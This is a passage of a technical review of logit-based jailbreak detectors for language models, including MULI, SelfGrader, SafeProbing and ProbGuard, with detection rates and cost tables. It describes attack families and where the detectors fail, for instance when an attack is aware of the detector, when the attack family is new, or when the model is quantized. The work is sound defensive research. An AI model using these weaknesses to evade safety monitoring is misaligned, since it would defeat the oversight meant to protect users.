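A fairer objection is that MULI was trained on prompts from the same collection as the test, and its rivals were not. Cross-dataset tests remove this advantage. MULI trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M still detected 33.43 per cent of toxic prompts in ToxicChat at the 0.1 per cent level, far more than either rival. MULI trained on ToxicChat detected 31.31 per cent of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, less than half of what OpenAI's service detected. On a third collection, published by OpenAI for testing moderation tools, both versions of MULI detected about 25 per cent, and each rival about 15 per cent. MULI therefore often, but not always, beats its rivals on unfamiliar prompts. OpenAI's service does particularly well where the toxic prompts are obvious. It gave a score above 0.5 to 71.5 per cent of the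 toxic prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but to only 14.9 per cent of those in ToxicChat.

MULI needs few examples to become useful. With ten training prompts, only one of them toxic, it detected 60.77 per cent of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent and 13.81 per cent at 0.1 per cent. At the stricter 0.1 per cent, detection rose to 32.87 per cent with 100 training prompts, fell to 27.90 per cent with 1,000 and rose to 41.44 per cent with 4,000. The drop is probably another effect of the noisy threshold.

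### What MULI's results depend on

If MULI works by picking up suppressed refusals, it should work best on models with strong safety training. Hu and colleagues trained versions of it on 15 models and compared each detector's performance with its model's resistance to human-written jailbreaks in HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. The more resistant models generally gave better detectors. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent on ToxicChat, detectors trained on the Llama-2 models caught 44 to 46 per cent of toxic prompts, compared with 33 per cent for Vicuna-7B and 28 to 29 per cent for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

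The results for the weakest models don't fully fit this explanation. A detector built on GPT-2, which was released in 2019 without any safety training, still found 40.88 per cent of toxic prompts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. One built on Flan-T5-XL, an early instruction-following model, found 57.18 per cent, more than LlamaGuard. Neither model had learned to refuse, so their first-token probabilities must carry other information about the prompt, most likely its topic and tone. A detector that learns a separate weight for every token can use that information too. On a well-aligned model, MULI probably works partly by detecting refusal and partly as an ordinary text classifier.

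Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, made detection much less effective at a low false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the share of toxic prompts detected fell from 43.92 to 18.23 per cent for Llama-2-7B and from 46.13 to 24.03 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter version. At a rate of 10 per cent, the smaller model lost only about five percentage points. Hu and colleagues do not explain the loss. Rounding the parameters slightly changes every logit, and these errors would matter most when a detector has to separate the few highest-scoring harmless prompts from the rest. An operator who runs a compressed model should test the detector on that version.

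Among MULI's clearest mistakes, the harmless prompts with high scores mostly concern sex, and several are requests for fiction. One toxic prompt with a low score contains a crude insult in a long passage about a professor, but the request is only to check whether two texts contain the same names. Another is a request for "Walter White's recipe", which seems harmful only if the reader knows that the character makes methamphetamine in a television series. A third is a complaint about a classmate with a request for the model's opinion. It is hard to see why a model should refuse this one, so part of the error rate reflects disagreement about what counts as toxic.

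MULI assumes that the operator has a well-aligned model, access to its full set of logits, and labelled prompts that resemble the real traffic. Hu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who know about it.

### Low confidence as a warning sign

Later detectors look for a different symptom. A jailbreak sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, and this conflict might leave it unsure how to begin. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use this idea in Free Jailbreak Detection. Their score is simply the probability of the most likely first token, whichever token that is:

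$$P = \max_v \; \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{\tau}\right)_v$$

Here $z$ denotes the logits at the first position and $\tau$ the temperature. The detector flags the prompt if $P$ falls below a threshold. $P$ is high whether the model confidently begins a refusal or confidently begins an innocent answer. The detector therefore targets jailbreaks that may be working, and tends to let through plain harmful requests that the model is about to refuse anyway.

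The operator strengthens the signal by putting a short affirmative instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of every prompt and tuning the temperature on labelled prompts. Temperature never changes the order of tokens after a single prompt, but it can change which of two prompts has the higher top probability. In an example from Chen and colleagues with three-token vocabularies, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give the top token a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2. With logits of 10, 8 and 8, the probability falls from 0.79 to 0.58, so the order of the two prompts reverses. Raising the temperature lowers the top token's probability more when several competitors are close behind it, which Chen and colleagues report is usually the case after a jailbreak.

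The tests mainly used chat models from 2023, with equal numbers of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is random guessing) for AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreak text with a genetic algorithm.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence only | 0.874 | 0.162 | 0.659 |
| With tuned temperature | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.708 |
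| With added instruction | 0.944 | 0.786 | 0.845 |
| With both | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.895 |

The value of 0.162 means that Vicuna was usually more confident after a jailbreak than after an ordinary prompt, the opposite of what the method assumes. The reversal was almost complete on Vicuna-13B, where the AUC was 0.047 even after tuning the temperature. Adding the instruction raised it to 0.937. Jailbreaks therefore do not always lower a model's confidence, and on some models nearly all of the useful signal comes from the instruction.

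Chen and colleagues attribute the added instruction's effect to attention. With an ordinary prompt, the model is free to follow the instruction, which raises its confidence in its first token, whereas a jailbreak draws attention away from the instruction. In their attribution analysis of Vicuna-7B, the instruction contributed more to the first token after ordinary prompts, which fits this account. The effect doesn't depend entirely on the instruction's wording. On Llama-2-7B, four other instructions, including "Let's think step by step", all raised the AUC for AutoDAN, though three of them slightly lowered it for Cipher, an attack that hides the request in a code.

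The method adds very little computation. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama-2 took 394 seconds on a set of ordinary prompts without detection and 396 seconds with it. SmoothLLM, which compares the answers to several altered copies of each prompt, took 1,568 seconds. However, the added instruction becomes part of every prompt, so it also changes the answers to harmless requests. The semantic similarity between answers with and without the instruction was 0.74, where identical texts score 1.

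Operators can also train the instruction by replacing its words with learned vectors. Training pushes the first-token distribution towards a single token on ordinary prompts and towards uniformity on jailbreaks. On Vicuna-7B, the AUC rose from 0.796 to 0.997 for AutoDAN, and from 0.863 to 0.931 for Cipher, which was not in the training data.

An attacker who knows the method and has the model's parameters can defeat the detector. When Chen and colleagues built an attack that took the detector into account, the AUC on Vicuna-7B fell to 0.476. When they prepared the same kind of attack on a different model, the AUC was still about 0.9. They suggest keeping the detection method secret, but secrecy offers little protection once an open model and a published detector are in wide use.

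### Learning the shape of the distribution

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar observation but has a classifier learn to recognize jailbreaks. The paper measures the spread of the first-token probabilities by their entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, and four equally likely tokens give 1.39. After ordinary prompts, one or two tokens usually had most of the probability. Jailbreaks tended to spread it over more tokens, which raised the entropy.

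Their detector takes the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions of the answer and records the negative logarithm of each:

$$h_{ij} = -\ln p_{i(j)}, \qquad i = 1,\dots,5, \quad j = 1,\dots,50$$

Here $p_{i(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest probability at position $i$. The 250 numbers go to a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. They describe the shape of the distribution but not which token each probability belongs to, so a likely "Sorry" looks the same as a likely "Sure". The model must also choose four tokens before all five positions can be read, so the name "single-pass" is not strictly accurate, but the service can hold those tokens back until it has a decision.

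Candogan and colleagues measured true positive rates only on jailbreaks that had succeeded. On Llama-2-7B, the detector caught 99.75 per cent of GCG attacks, which append a machine-optimised string to the request, and all AutoDAN attacks. It wrongly flagged 0.25 per cent of ordinary instructions and none of 2,000 factual questions. On Vicuna-13B, it caught 99 per cent of GCG attacks and 95.75 per cent of AutoDAN attacks, but only 79.33 per cent of PAIR attacks, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. It also flagged about 12 per cent of harmless prompts, which is far too many for most services.

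On Vicuna-13B, plain first-token confidence ranked AutoDAN attacks and harmless requests almost entirely in the wrong order. The two methods probably differ because Chen and colleagues decide in advance that low confidence signals an attack, whereas a classifier can learn that unusually high confidence is suspicious too. The contradictory pattern may depend on how far an attack shifts the model. A jailbreak that barely overcomes the tendency to refuse would leave refusal and compliance tokens with similar probabilities, while one that overcomes it completely would give "Sure" most of the probability.

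The flexibility of a trained classifier is a disadvantage when the attack is new. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on Vicuna-13B detected after training on one type of attack.

| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.00 | 0.00 | 34.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.00 | 98.50 | 13.25 |
| PAIR | 5.33 | 0.00 | 82.67 |

A detector trained on AutoDAN missed every GCG attack, and one trained on GCG missed every AutoDAN attack. Detectors transferred better between related attacks. One trained on PAIR caught 84 per cent of attacks by PAP, which also uses a language model to rewrite requests, though that test set was small. Candogan and colleagues conclude that the training data must include an example of each family of attack, and they consider this a minor burden because retraining takes seconds. However, retraining cannot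 help until someone has found the first attack of a new family.

The detector can also flag harmless prompts that are unlike its training data. On Vicuna-13B, it flagged 67.6 per cent of coding tasks. Candogan and colleagues reduced this to 8.6 per cent by adding 200 examples of coding tasks to the training data. On Llama-2, the detector flagged only 0.2 per cent without those examples.

For commercial models that return only the five most likely tokens at each position, Candogan and colleagues read the probabilities at 25 positions instead of five. This version caught 87 per cent of successful attacks on GPT-3.5, 85 per cent on GPT-4 and 91 per cent on GPT-4o-mini, with false positive rates between 9.5 and 13.3 per cent. The GPT-4 figure is based on only 40 attacks. Reading 25 positions also delays the decision until the model is well into its answer.

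They also tried to evade their own detector on Llama-2 with an attack designed to produce both a harmful answer and a normal-looking distribution. It never succeeded within 500 steps, whereas the ordinary attack usually needed between 20 and 300. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one kind of attack, and Chen and colleagues' method failed a similar test.

### Asking the model for a grade

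A jailbreak changes how the model begins its answer, so all of these detectors depend on a signal that the attacker is trying to alter. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by prompting the model to grade how malicious the user's request is on a numerical scale. The detector then reads the probabilities of those numbers at the first position of the reply. This gives an explicit judgement of the request, which may differ from whether the model would refuse it.

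Generating a single grade would throw away information, since a model torn between 4 and 6 would have to commit to one of them. SelfGrader takes the average instead. It applies softmax to the logits of the number tokens alone and weights each number by its probability:

$$s = \sum_{i=0}^{Q-1} i \cdot \hat{p}_i$$

Here $Q$ is the count of numbers on the scale, usually 101, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability of the number $i$ among them. Before averaging, SelfGrader drops all but the most likely fifth of the numbers and rescales the rest. A second prompt asks how benign the request is, and the final score combines the two grades with equal weight:

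$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{malicious}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(Q - 1 - s_{\text{benign}}\big)$$

Suppose the model grades on a scale from 0 to 9 and, for the first question, assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the grades 7, 8 and 9. The average grade is 8.1. If the average benign grade is 1.4, reversing it gives 9 − 1.4 = 7.6, and the final score is the mean of 8.1 and 7.6, which is 7.85. SelfGrader flags requests that score above the midpoint of the scale, 4.5.

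Both prompts include example requests with their grades, to show the model how to use the scale. Zhang and colleagues generated these with GPT-5 and checked them by hand. They also prove a bound on how far the score can be from an ideal grade, but the bound includes the model's own error multiplied by the length of the scale. Unless that error is measured, the bound is little help in predicting how accurate a particular model will be.

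On Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader let through an average of 2.51 per cent of the prompts from six attacks, compared with 70.05 per cent for Llama Guard applied to the request. The average attack success rate fell from 9.98 to 0.11 per cent. SelfGrader did worst on Bengali translations of harmful requests, letting through 11.75 per cent. It flagged no maths or coding tasks, 1.36 per cent of ordinary instructions and 6.3 per cent of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The OR-Bench figure is the most relevant one for a service that receives sensitive but legitimate questions.

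SelfGrader did even better on the Qwen models, perhaps suspiciously so. With Qwen2.5-7B, it blocked all 2,215 jailbreak prompts and flagged none of the 2,119 harmless ones, including the thousand from OR-Bench. Perfect separation on this many prompts should be replicated independently. SelfGrader also blocked every jailbreak on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, but the attacks succeeded only 0.11 per cent of the time on that model even without a defence.

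Removing parts of the method shows how much each contributes on Llama-3-8B:

| Version | Jailbreak prompts let through (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.51 | 1.91 |
| No graded examples | 70.27 | 0.70 |
| Only the malicious question | 1.16 | 29.26 |
| Only the benign question | 48.47 | 0.17 |

Each question alone has a strong bias, and averaging the two largely cancels it. However, Zhang and colleagues kept the threshold at the midpoint throughout, so some of the loss in the reduced versions may come from scores shifting up or down together, which a new threshold could correct.

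An operator can also use the examples to change what counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues added medical questions to the forbidden categories and supplied matching examples. SelfGrader then blocked 94.31 per cent of questions from a medical exam, up from 0.42 per cent, while false positives on ordinary instructions barely changed. Llama-3-8B normally answers such medical questions, so a detector that measures the model's tendency to refuse could not have made this change without retraining.

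SelfGrader relies on the model to recognise harm when asked and to keep to the grading task even though the text it grades contains the jailbreak. Less capable models do this less reliably. Vicuna-13B, from 2023, let through 55.2 per cent of jailbreaks written by people, and an average of 18.5 per cent across all six attacks. Its tokenizer has single tokens only for the digits 0 to 9, so it also had to use a coarser scale. A shorter scale by itself makes detection modestly worse. Llama-3-8B let through 11.07 per cent of jailbreaks when Zhang and colleagues reduced its scale to two numbers.

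Grading also takes longer than reading logits that the model computes anyway, because the model has to process two additional prompts. On Llama-3-8B, grading took 0.77 seconds and the response took 0.86 seconds, so a user who has to wait for the grade waits almost twice as long. On Qwen3.5-9B, grading took 1.25 seconds and the response took 9.50 seconds.

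## Following the probabilities while the answer is written

A detector that reads only the first position decides before the model has written anything, but some answers later shift from compliance towards refusal. Park and colleagues tracked the compliance-refusal margin through whole answers. In 40.0 per cent of failed jailbreaks, the margin favoured compliance before the first token but, on average, favoured refusal during the answer. The same reversal occurred in only 7.7 per cent of successful jailbreaks.

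An answer can also open harmlessly and turn harmful a few sentences later. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has agreed to write a guide to identity theft and begins with a paragraph that only announces what the guide will cover. The harmful material starts with the first list of methods, long after a first-token detector has made its decision.

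Qi and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's predictions mostly at the first few tokens, so refusal tokens may stay improbable in the middle of a harmful answer. A detector that reads these later positions must either measure refusal very sensitively or ask the model a different question. Candogan and colleagues' detector avoids the problem by stopping after five positions and giving a single verdict.

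### The margin over time

Temporal Logit Observability, Park and colleagues' method, computes the margin at every step of the answer. The value $S_0$ is the margin before the first token, and $S_t$ is the margin from which the model chooses token $t$. A positive value means that the listed compliance tokens have higher logits on average than the listed refusal tokens. The crossing time is the first step at which refusal dominates:

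$$t_{\text{cross}} = \min\{\,t \geq 1 : S_t < 0\,\}$$

An answer whose margin never becomes negative counts as crossing later than all others. In one example, Park and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the same harmful question under two attacks. The margin became negative at token 5 under the attack that failed and at token 42 under the attack that succeeded.

The experiment covered four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and three kinds of attack: GCG; DeepInception, which wraps the request in fiction; and a multi-turn attack, which leads up to the request over several messages. Each of the twelve combinations of model and attack used 60 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which gave 720 answers. Llama Guard classified 285 of them as harmful, an attack success rate of 39.6 per cent.

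Park and colleagues then tested how well each measure separates successful attacks from failed ones. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The keyword baseline searches the answer's text for refusal phrases.

| Measure | All 720 answers pooled | Average of the 12 combinations | Llama with GCG | Qwen with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 | 0.935 | 0.511 |
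| Average margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 | 0.964 | 0.550 |
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 | 0.987 | 0.519 |
| Average margin, whole answer | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.920 | 0.516 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.855 | 0.540 |

Crossing time scores best in the pooled column, but pooled scores also depend on how well a measure tells the combinations apart. DeepInception succeeded on Mistral 80 per cent of the time, and the multi-turn attack succeeded on Llama 5 per cent of the time. If Mistral's answers tend to cross later than Llama's for any reason, crossing time will rank most pairs of a success and a failure correctly, even if it cannot separate successes from failures within either model.

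Within a single combination, crossing time does slightly worse on average than the keyword baseline and also worse than the margin before the first token. The average margin over the first five tokens does a little better than either. Its main advantage over the keywords is speed, because it is available after five tokens.

Results also differ widely between models. The five-token average had an AUC of 0.883 on Llama and 0.574 on Qwen. For Qwen under GCG, every measure in the table, including the keywords, is close to chance. The near-perfect figures for Llama under GCG are based on only five successful attacks.

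Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. Two of the researchers checked 240 answers by hand, choosing many on which the automatic judges had disagreed. They called 108 of the answers ambiguous or only partly harmful, and Llama Guard agreed with them on 102 of the other 132. The pooled AUC for crossing time was 0.804 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.734 with a classifier from HarmBench.

Brief dips below zero matter less. When Park and colleagues required two consecutive steps on the side of refusal, the pooled AUC rose slightly, to 0.791. A classifier trained on thirteen features of the margin's path reached 0.826, but the caution about pooling applies to that figure too.

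### Calibration against harmful and harmless answers

A margin of 2 on Qwen and a margin of 2 on Llama do not mean the same thing, because the models' logits differ in scale and baseline. Park and colleagues therefore place successful attacks on a scale between two reference groups. One group is all the harmful prompts in a combination. The other is 60 harmless prompts written in the format of the same attack. For any summary $M$ of the margin, the relative position is

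$$\text{RP} = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{harmless}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where each term is an average over its group. A value of 0 means that successful attacks look like harmful prompts in general, and 1 means that they look like harmless ones. Park and colleagues compute this once for the margin before the first token and once for the average margin during the answer.

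With DeepInception on Llama, the average margin before the first token was 4.43 for harmful prompts and 6.50 for harmless ones. Successful attacks had a relative position of 0.35, about a third of the way from the first average to the second, and this rose to 0.84 during the answer. On Qwen, the attack succeeded about as often (58.3 per cent, against 55.0 on Llama), but the relative position was 0.14 before the first token and 0.31 during the answer. So models with similar attack success rates can differ in when a successful attack starts to resemble a harmless conversation. Such differences might help a developer decide whether to check a model before or during its answer.

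The scale has some awkward properties. Successful attacks belong to the harmful reference group themselves, so the numerator shrinks as attacks succeed more often:

$$M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}} = (1 - \text{ASR})\,(M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{failed}})$$

When the attack success rate (ASR) is 80 per cent, only a fifth of the real difference between successful and failed attacks remains. The denominator can also change sign. Under GCG, harmless prompts had a lower average margin during the answer than harmful prompts on both Mistral and Qwen, so moving towards "harmless" in those cases means moving towards refusal tokens. A permutation test found no reliable displacement in five of the twelve combinations.

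Relative position also describes groups of answers whose outcomes a judge has already decided. It can help researchers compare attacks, but they cannot use it to score a new request.

### Stopping an answer that does not turn towards refusal

Park and colleagues based a simple rule for live use on crossing time. If the margin has not crossed below zero within the first five tokens, the system stops the answer and replaces it with a standard refusal. Over all 720 harmful prompts, this lowered the attack success rate from 39.6 to 13.1 per cent. The table gives the percentages before and after for each combination.

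| Model | GCG | Multi-turn | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8.3 → 1.7 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 55.0 → 8.3 |
| Mistral | 56.7 → 53.3 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 80.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen | 76.7 → 8.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 | 58.3 → 5.0 |
| Gemma | 33.3 → 11.7 | 18.3 → 18.3 | 38.3 → 0.0 |

The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, so the margin must have dipped below zero within five tokens in every answer, but the model still complied. On Gemma, the average margin stayed positive in every answer, so the dips were brief.

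The large drop for Qwen under GCG also probably came mostly from blocking answers indiscriminately. The rule stopped 41 of the 46 successful attacks, but crossing time barely distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, so the rule probably stopped a similar share of the answers that were already safe.

As worded, the rule should stop nearly all harmless answers, because they are unlikely to turn towards refusal. Park and colleagues nevertheless report a false positive rate of 0.0 per cent on plain harmless queries. Their appendices give the same rule, halting whenever $t_{\text{cross}} > 5$, and attribute the figure to "a separate check", but don't include the crossing times of the harmless answers. If the check used this rule, the margin must have fallen below zero within five tokens in every plain harmless answer.

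That is possible, because the margin can be negative without any move towards refusal. Once an ordinary answer is under way, few words on either list are likely to come next, so small differences between unlikely tokens determine the sign. The averages for harmless prompts in the GCG format support this explanation. Over the whole answer, the margin was −0.53 on Llama, −0.52 on Mistral and −0.60 on Qwen, and it was positive only on Gemma. Park and colleagues attribute the sign on harmless prompts mainly to the prompt's format.

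On this reading, the rule stops answers in which compliance words such as "Step", "First" and "Guide" stay more probable than refusal words for the first five tokens. That pattern may be common in jailbroken answers, but it could also occur in harmless instructions. The result would also depend on the word lists. When Park and colleagues added entries to the compliance list in a test on Llama, the average margin during the answer moved from −1.44 to +0.52. Before relying on the rule, an operator should measure the crossing times of plain harmless answers to see whether it would stop them too.

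Harmless prompts in the format of an attack show what can go wrong. The rule stopped 46.0 per cent of them. Park and colleagues then added a second condition, so that the rule halts an answer only if the margin before the first token was also below 6.3:

$$\text{halt if} \quad t_{\text{cross}} > 5 \;\text{ and }\; S_0 < 6.3$$

The extra condition cut false halts to 12.6 per cent, but it also reduced the drop in the attack success rate from 26.5 to 17.1 percentage points, leaving that rate at 22.5 per cent. False halts disappeared on Gemma and Qwen but barely fell on Mistral, from 45.6 to 44.4 per cent. Mistral's average margins before the first token were between 3.1 and 5.3 on harmless prompts, so nearly all of these prompts met the extra condition. On Qwen, even harmful prompts had average margins above 6.3, and the rule lost more than half of its benefit. A separate threshold for each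 model would probably work better.

Park and colleagues present the rule as a way to probe the model's behaviour, not as a complete defence. They also exclude attackers who deliberately manipulate the logits.

### Checking whether a disclaimer would fit

Jailbroken models sometimes finish a harmful answer with a warning about it. SafeProbing, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses this tendency to detect harmful text without waiting for refusal tokens to appear. If a warning would be a natural continuation of the text so far, the text is probably harmful.

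At selected steps, SafeProbing takes a copy of the conversation and the unfinished answer and appends the words "Note that this is". It then computes how likely the model would be to continue with "illegal and unethical". The user never sees the added words, and the real answer continues as if nothing had happened. The score is the average negative log-probability of the phrase:

$$L_t = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P\big(d_i \mid x,\, y_{\leq t},\, s,\, d_{<i}\big)$$

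Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\leq t}$ the answer up to token $t$, $s$ the added opening and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low score means the model gives the disclaimer a high probability. If the score falls below 2.0 at any check, SafeProbing stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal. A score of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability per token of $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

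In the identity theft example, the score after the introductory paragraph was 4.37, a typical probability of about 0.01. After the first item in the list of methods, it was 0.161, or about 0.85. After the closing paragraph, on how such knowledge helps people protect themselves, the score was back up to 5.29, so a check of the finished answer alone would have passed it.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the timing matters. The table shows defence success rates for Qwen2.5-7B with a fine-tuned version of the probe. This rate is the percentage of harmful prompts that ended in a safe output, or 100 minus the attack success rate. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of attack strategies, ReNeLLM hides the request in another task, and DRA disguises it for the model to reconstruct.

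| Steps checked | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Only after the full answer | 28.8 | 33.1 | 61.5 |
| Random 5 per cent | 93.1 | 81.5 | 93.3 |
| Random 20 per cent | 96.0 | 87.9 | 95.6 |

Checking 5 per cent of the steps is nearly as good as checking 20 per cent, probably because harmful passages tend to be long. At the 5 per cent rate, the chance that no check falls within a harmful passage is 60 per cent if the passage has ten tokens ($0.95^{10}$), but below 1 per cent if it has 100.

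More checks also give a harmless answer more chances to fall below the threshold by accident, but this does not seem to cancel the benefit. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful and harmless answers overlapped much less in their lowest scores than in their scores at the end.

### Training the probe

The model gives a useful signal without fine-tuning, and a small amount of fine-tuning improves it. For this, Zhao and colleagues used 600 prompt-and-answer pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers as harmful or harmless. They added 200 ordinary answers and 100 refusals, all labelled harmless. The refusals presumably train the probe to treat a disclaimer as out of place after a refusal.

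Training converts the average loss $L$ on the whole disclaimer, including "Note that this is", into a number between 0 and 1:

$$f(L) = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta L}}$$

Training then reduces the squared difference between $f(L)$ and the label, which is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for harmless ones. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value used for Qwen, $f(L)$ is 0.54 at a loss of 2, 0.09 at a loss of 6 and 0.02 at a loss of 9. The curve is nearly flat at high losses, so training has little further effect on answers where the disclaimer is already very unlikely. The model also trains on another 100 ordinary examples in the usual way, with a small weight, to keep it from changing too much.

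The original model still writes the answer, and the fine-tuned model only does the checking. The quality of the answers hardly changes. Qwen's accuracy on a set of school maths problems stayed at 81 per cent, and its average rating on general instructions went from 4.64 to 4.63 out of 5.

SafeProbing raised the average defence success rate against seven jailbreaks from 31.0 to 95.1 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3 to 98.2 per cent on Mistral-7B. These rates include answers that would have been safe without the defence, so they are not detection rates. SafeProbing also wrongly stopped 18 of Qwen's answers and 11 of Mistral's to the 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

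Fine-tuning the probe reduced the number of wrongly stopped answers at the same level of protection. On Qwen, the untrained probe with a threshold of 2.5 and the fine-tuned probe with a threshold of 2.0 both had an average defence success rate of 93.1 per cent across three of the attacks, but the untrained probe wrongly stopped 38 XSTest answers and the fine-tuned probe stopped 18. On Mistral, fine-tuning raised the success rate from 93.1 to 97.8 per cent and reduced the wrongly stopped answers from 51 to 11.

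The method transferred less well to some other models. Zhao and colleagues tested it on MaliciousInstruct, a smaller set of harmful prompts. Under the DRA attack, the defence success rate was 75 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, 69 on Qwen3-8B and 61 on GLM-4-9B, compared with at least 92 per cent on the same models under ReNeLLM and two other attacks. None of the attacks in these tests targets the probe.

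Zhao and colleagues chose the phrase "illegal and unethical" after comparing four candidates on Qwen under AutoDAN. It had by far the lowest average loss on harmful answers, 0.58, compared with 2.28 for "against the law" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". The comparison is incomplete because a lower loss on harmful answers helps only if the loss on harmless answers stays high. The other phrases might have worked with a different threshold.

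The SafeProbing paper attributes the results to latent "safety-awareness" that is suppressed by the model's tendency to produce fluent text. A simpler explanation is that people often write such warnings after text of this kind, and the model has learned the pattern. SafeProbing also worked well on Mistral, which gave safe answers to fewer than half of the plain harmful prompts before any defence. This suggests that the signal does not require strong refusal training, which makes SafeProbing more a test of whether the answer is harmful than of whether the model is inclined to refuse.

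### Predicting how an answer will end

An early fragment of an answer often leaves its ending open. "Here is an overview of" could introduce a dangerous recipe or a safety lecture. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, therefore train a separate model to estimate the probability that the answer will turn out unsafe:

$$C_k = P(\text{full answer is unsafe} \mid x, S_k)$$

Here $x$ is again the prompt, and $S_k$ stands for the state of the answer after $k$ tokens, not for the margin.

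For each training example, a model wrote the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer, and 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens each were sampled from there. A judge model labelled each continuation as safe or unsafe. The target is the fraction labelled unsafe, so 4 unsafe continuations out of 16 give a target of 0.25. This estimate is fairly rough. Compared with targets based on 128 continuations, targets based on 16 had a typical error of 0.07, and 3.6 per cent of the examples fell on the opposite side of the threshold between safe and unsafe.

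The guard, a version of the open model Qwen3, reads the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step so far. Different models have different vocabularies, so ProbGuard first converts each candidate token to text and then looks up the guard's own vector for that text, $e_{ij}$. The input for step $i$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by probability:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} \bar{p}_{ij}\, e_{ij}$$

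The bar means that the 50 probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "I" 0.4, the guard receives 0.6 times the vector for "Sure" plus 0.4 times the vector for "I", whichever token the model picks. This method needs only the top 50 probabilities, whereas Park and colleagues' margin needs the logits of every word on the lists.

Huang and colleagues tested the guard on Qwen3-8B with 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from HarmBench under six jailbreaks. The table shows average attack success rates in per cent when each defence decides after ten tokens, with GPT-5 as the judge.

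| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.83 | 37.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.67 | 1.17 |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.83 | 2.83 |

These rates are very low, but Huang and colleagues report no false positive rate for the guard on harmless requests. A defence that stopped every answer would score zero in both columns. The team set the threshold to balance missed cases against false alarms on a validation set, which rules out that extreme but doesn't show how often the guard would stop answers to ordinary users. All 3,000 training prompts were harmful, which is another reason to test the guard on harmless ones.

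The paper reports how closely ProbGuard's predictions match the sampled targets. For Qwen3-8B's answers to prompts from one dataset, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the two, was 0.0141, or a typical error of about 0.12. The best alternative, a monitor that classifies unfinished answers, scored 0.1151, or a typical error of 0.34. The comparison favours ProbGuard because it learned to predict exactly this quantity from the same judge model's labels.

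To test how much the token probabilities contribute, Huang and colleagues trained a version of the guard that received only the tokens the model wrote. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Input to the guard | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 0.0159 | 0.0286 | 0.0055 |
| Top-50 probabilities | 0.0141 | 0.0227 | 0.0043 |

The probabilities helped on all three models, but the improvement was small compared with the difference between ProbGuard and its rivals. On a second measure, which compares average predictions with average outcomes, the version with plain tokens was slightly better on Qwen and Gemma. The probabilities were clearly better on both measures only for Llama. The training data for this comparison came from Qwen, so the probabilities may mainly help the guard work on a different model.

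Waiting for more tokens also added little. The largest guard's Brier score improved from 0.0174 after 5 tokens to 0.0157 after 20. Most of ProbGuard's performance therefore probably comes from a capable model reading the prompt and the first words of the answer, trained on targets that reflect how such answers end. This makes ProbGuard weaker evidence for the value of token probabilities than one would expect from its design.

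### What each method costs

The three methods place their costs at different points. The table lists the extra work for each answer and the preparation each method needs.

| Method | Extra work while the model answers | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Halt rule of Park and colleagues | Averages of a few listed logits at each of the first five steps | Word lists and thresholds; no training |
| SafeProbing | A short extra computation at 5 to 20 per cent of steps | About 1,000 examples and light fine-tuning of a copy of the model |
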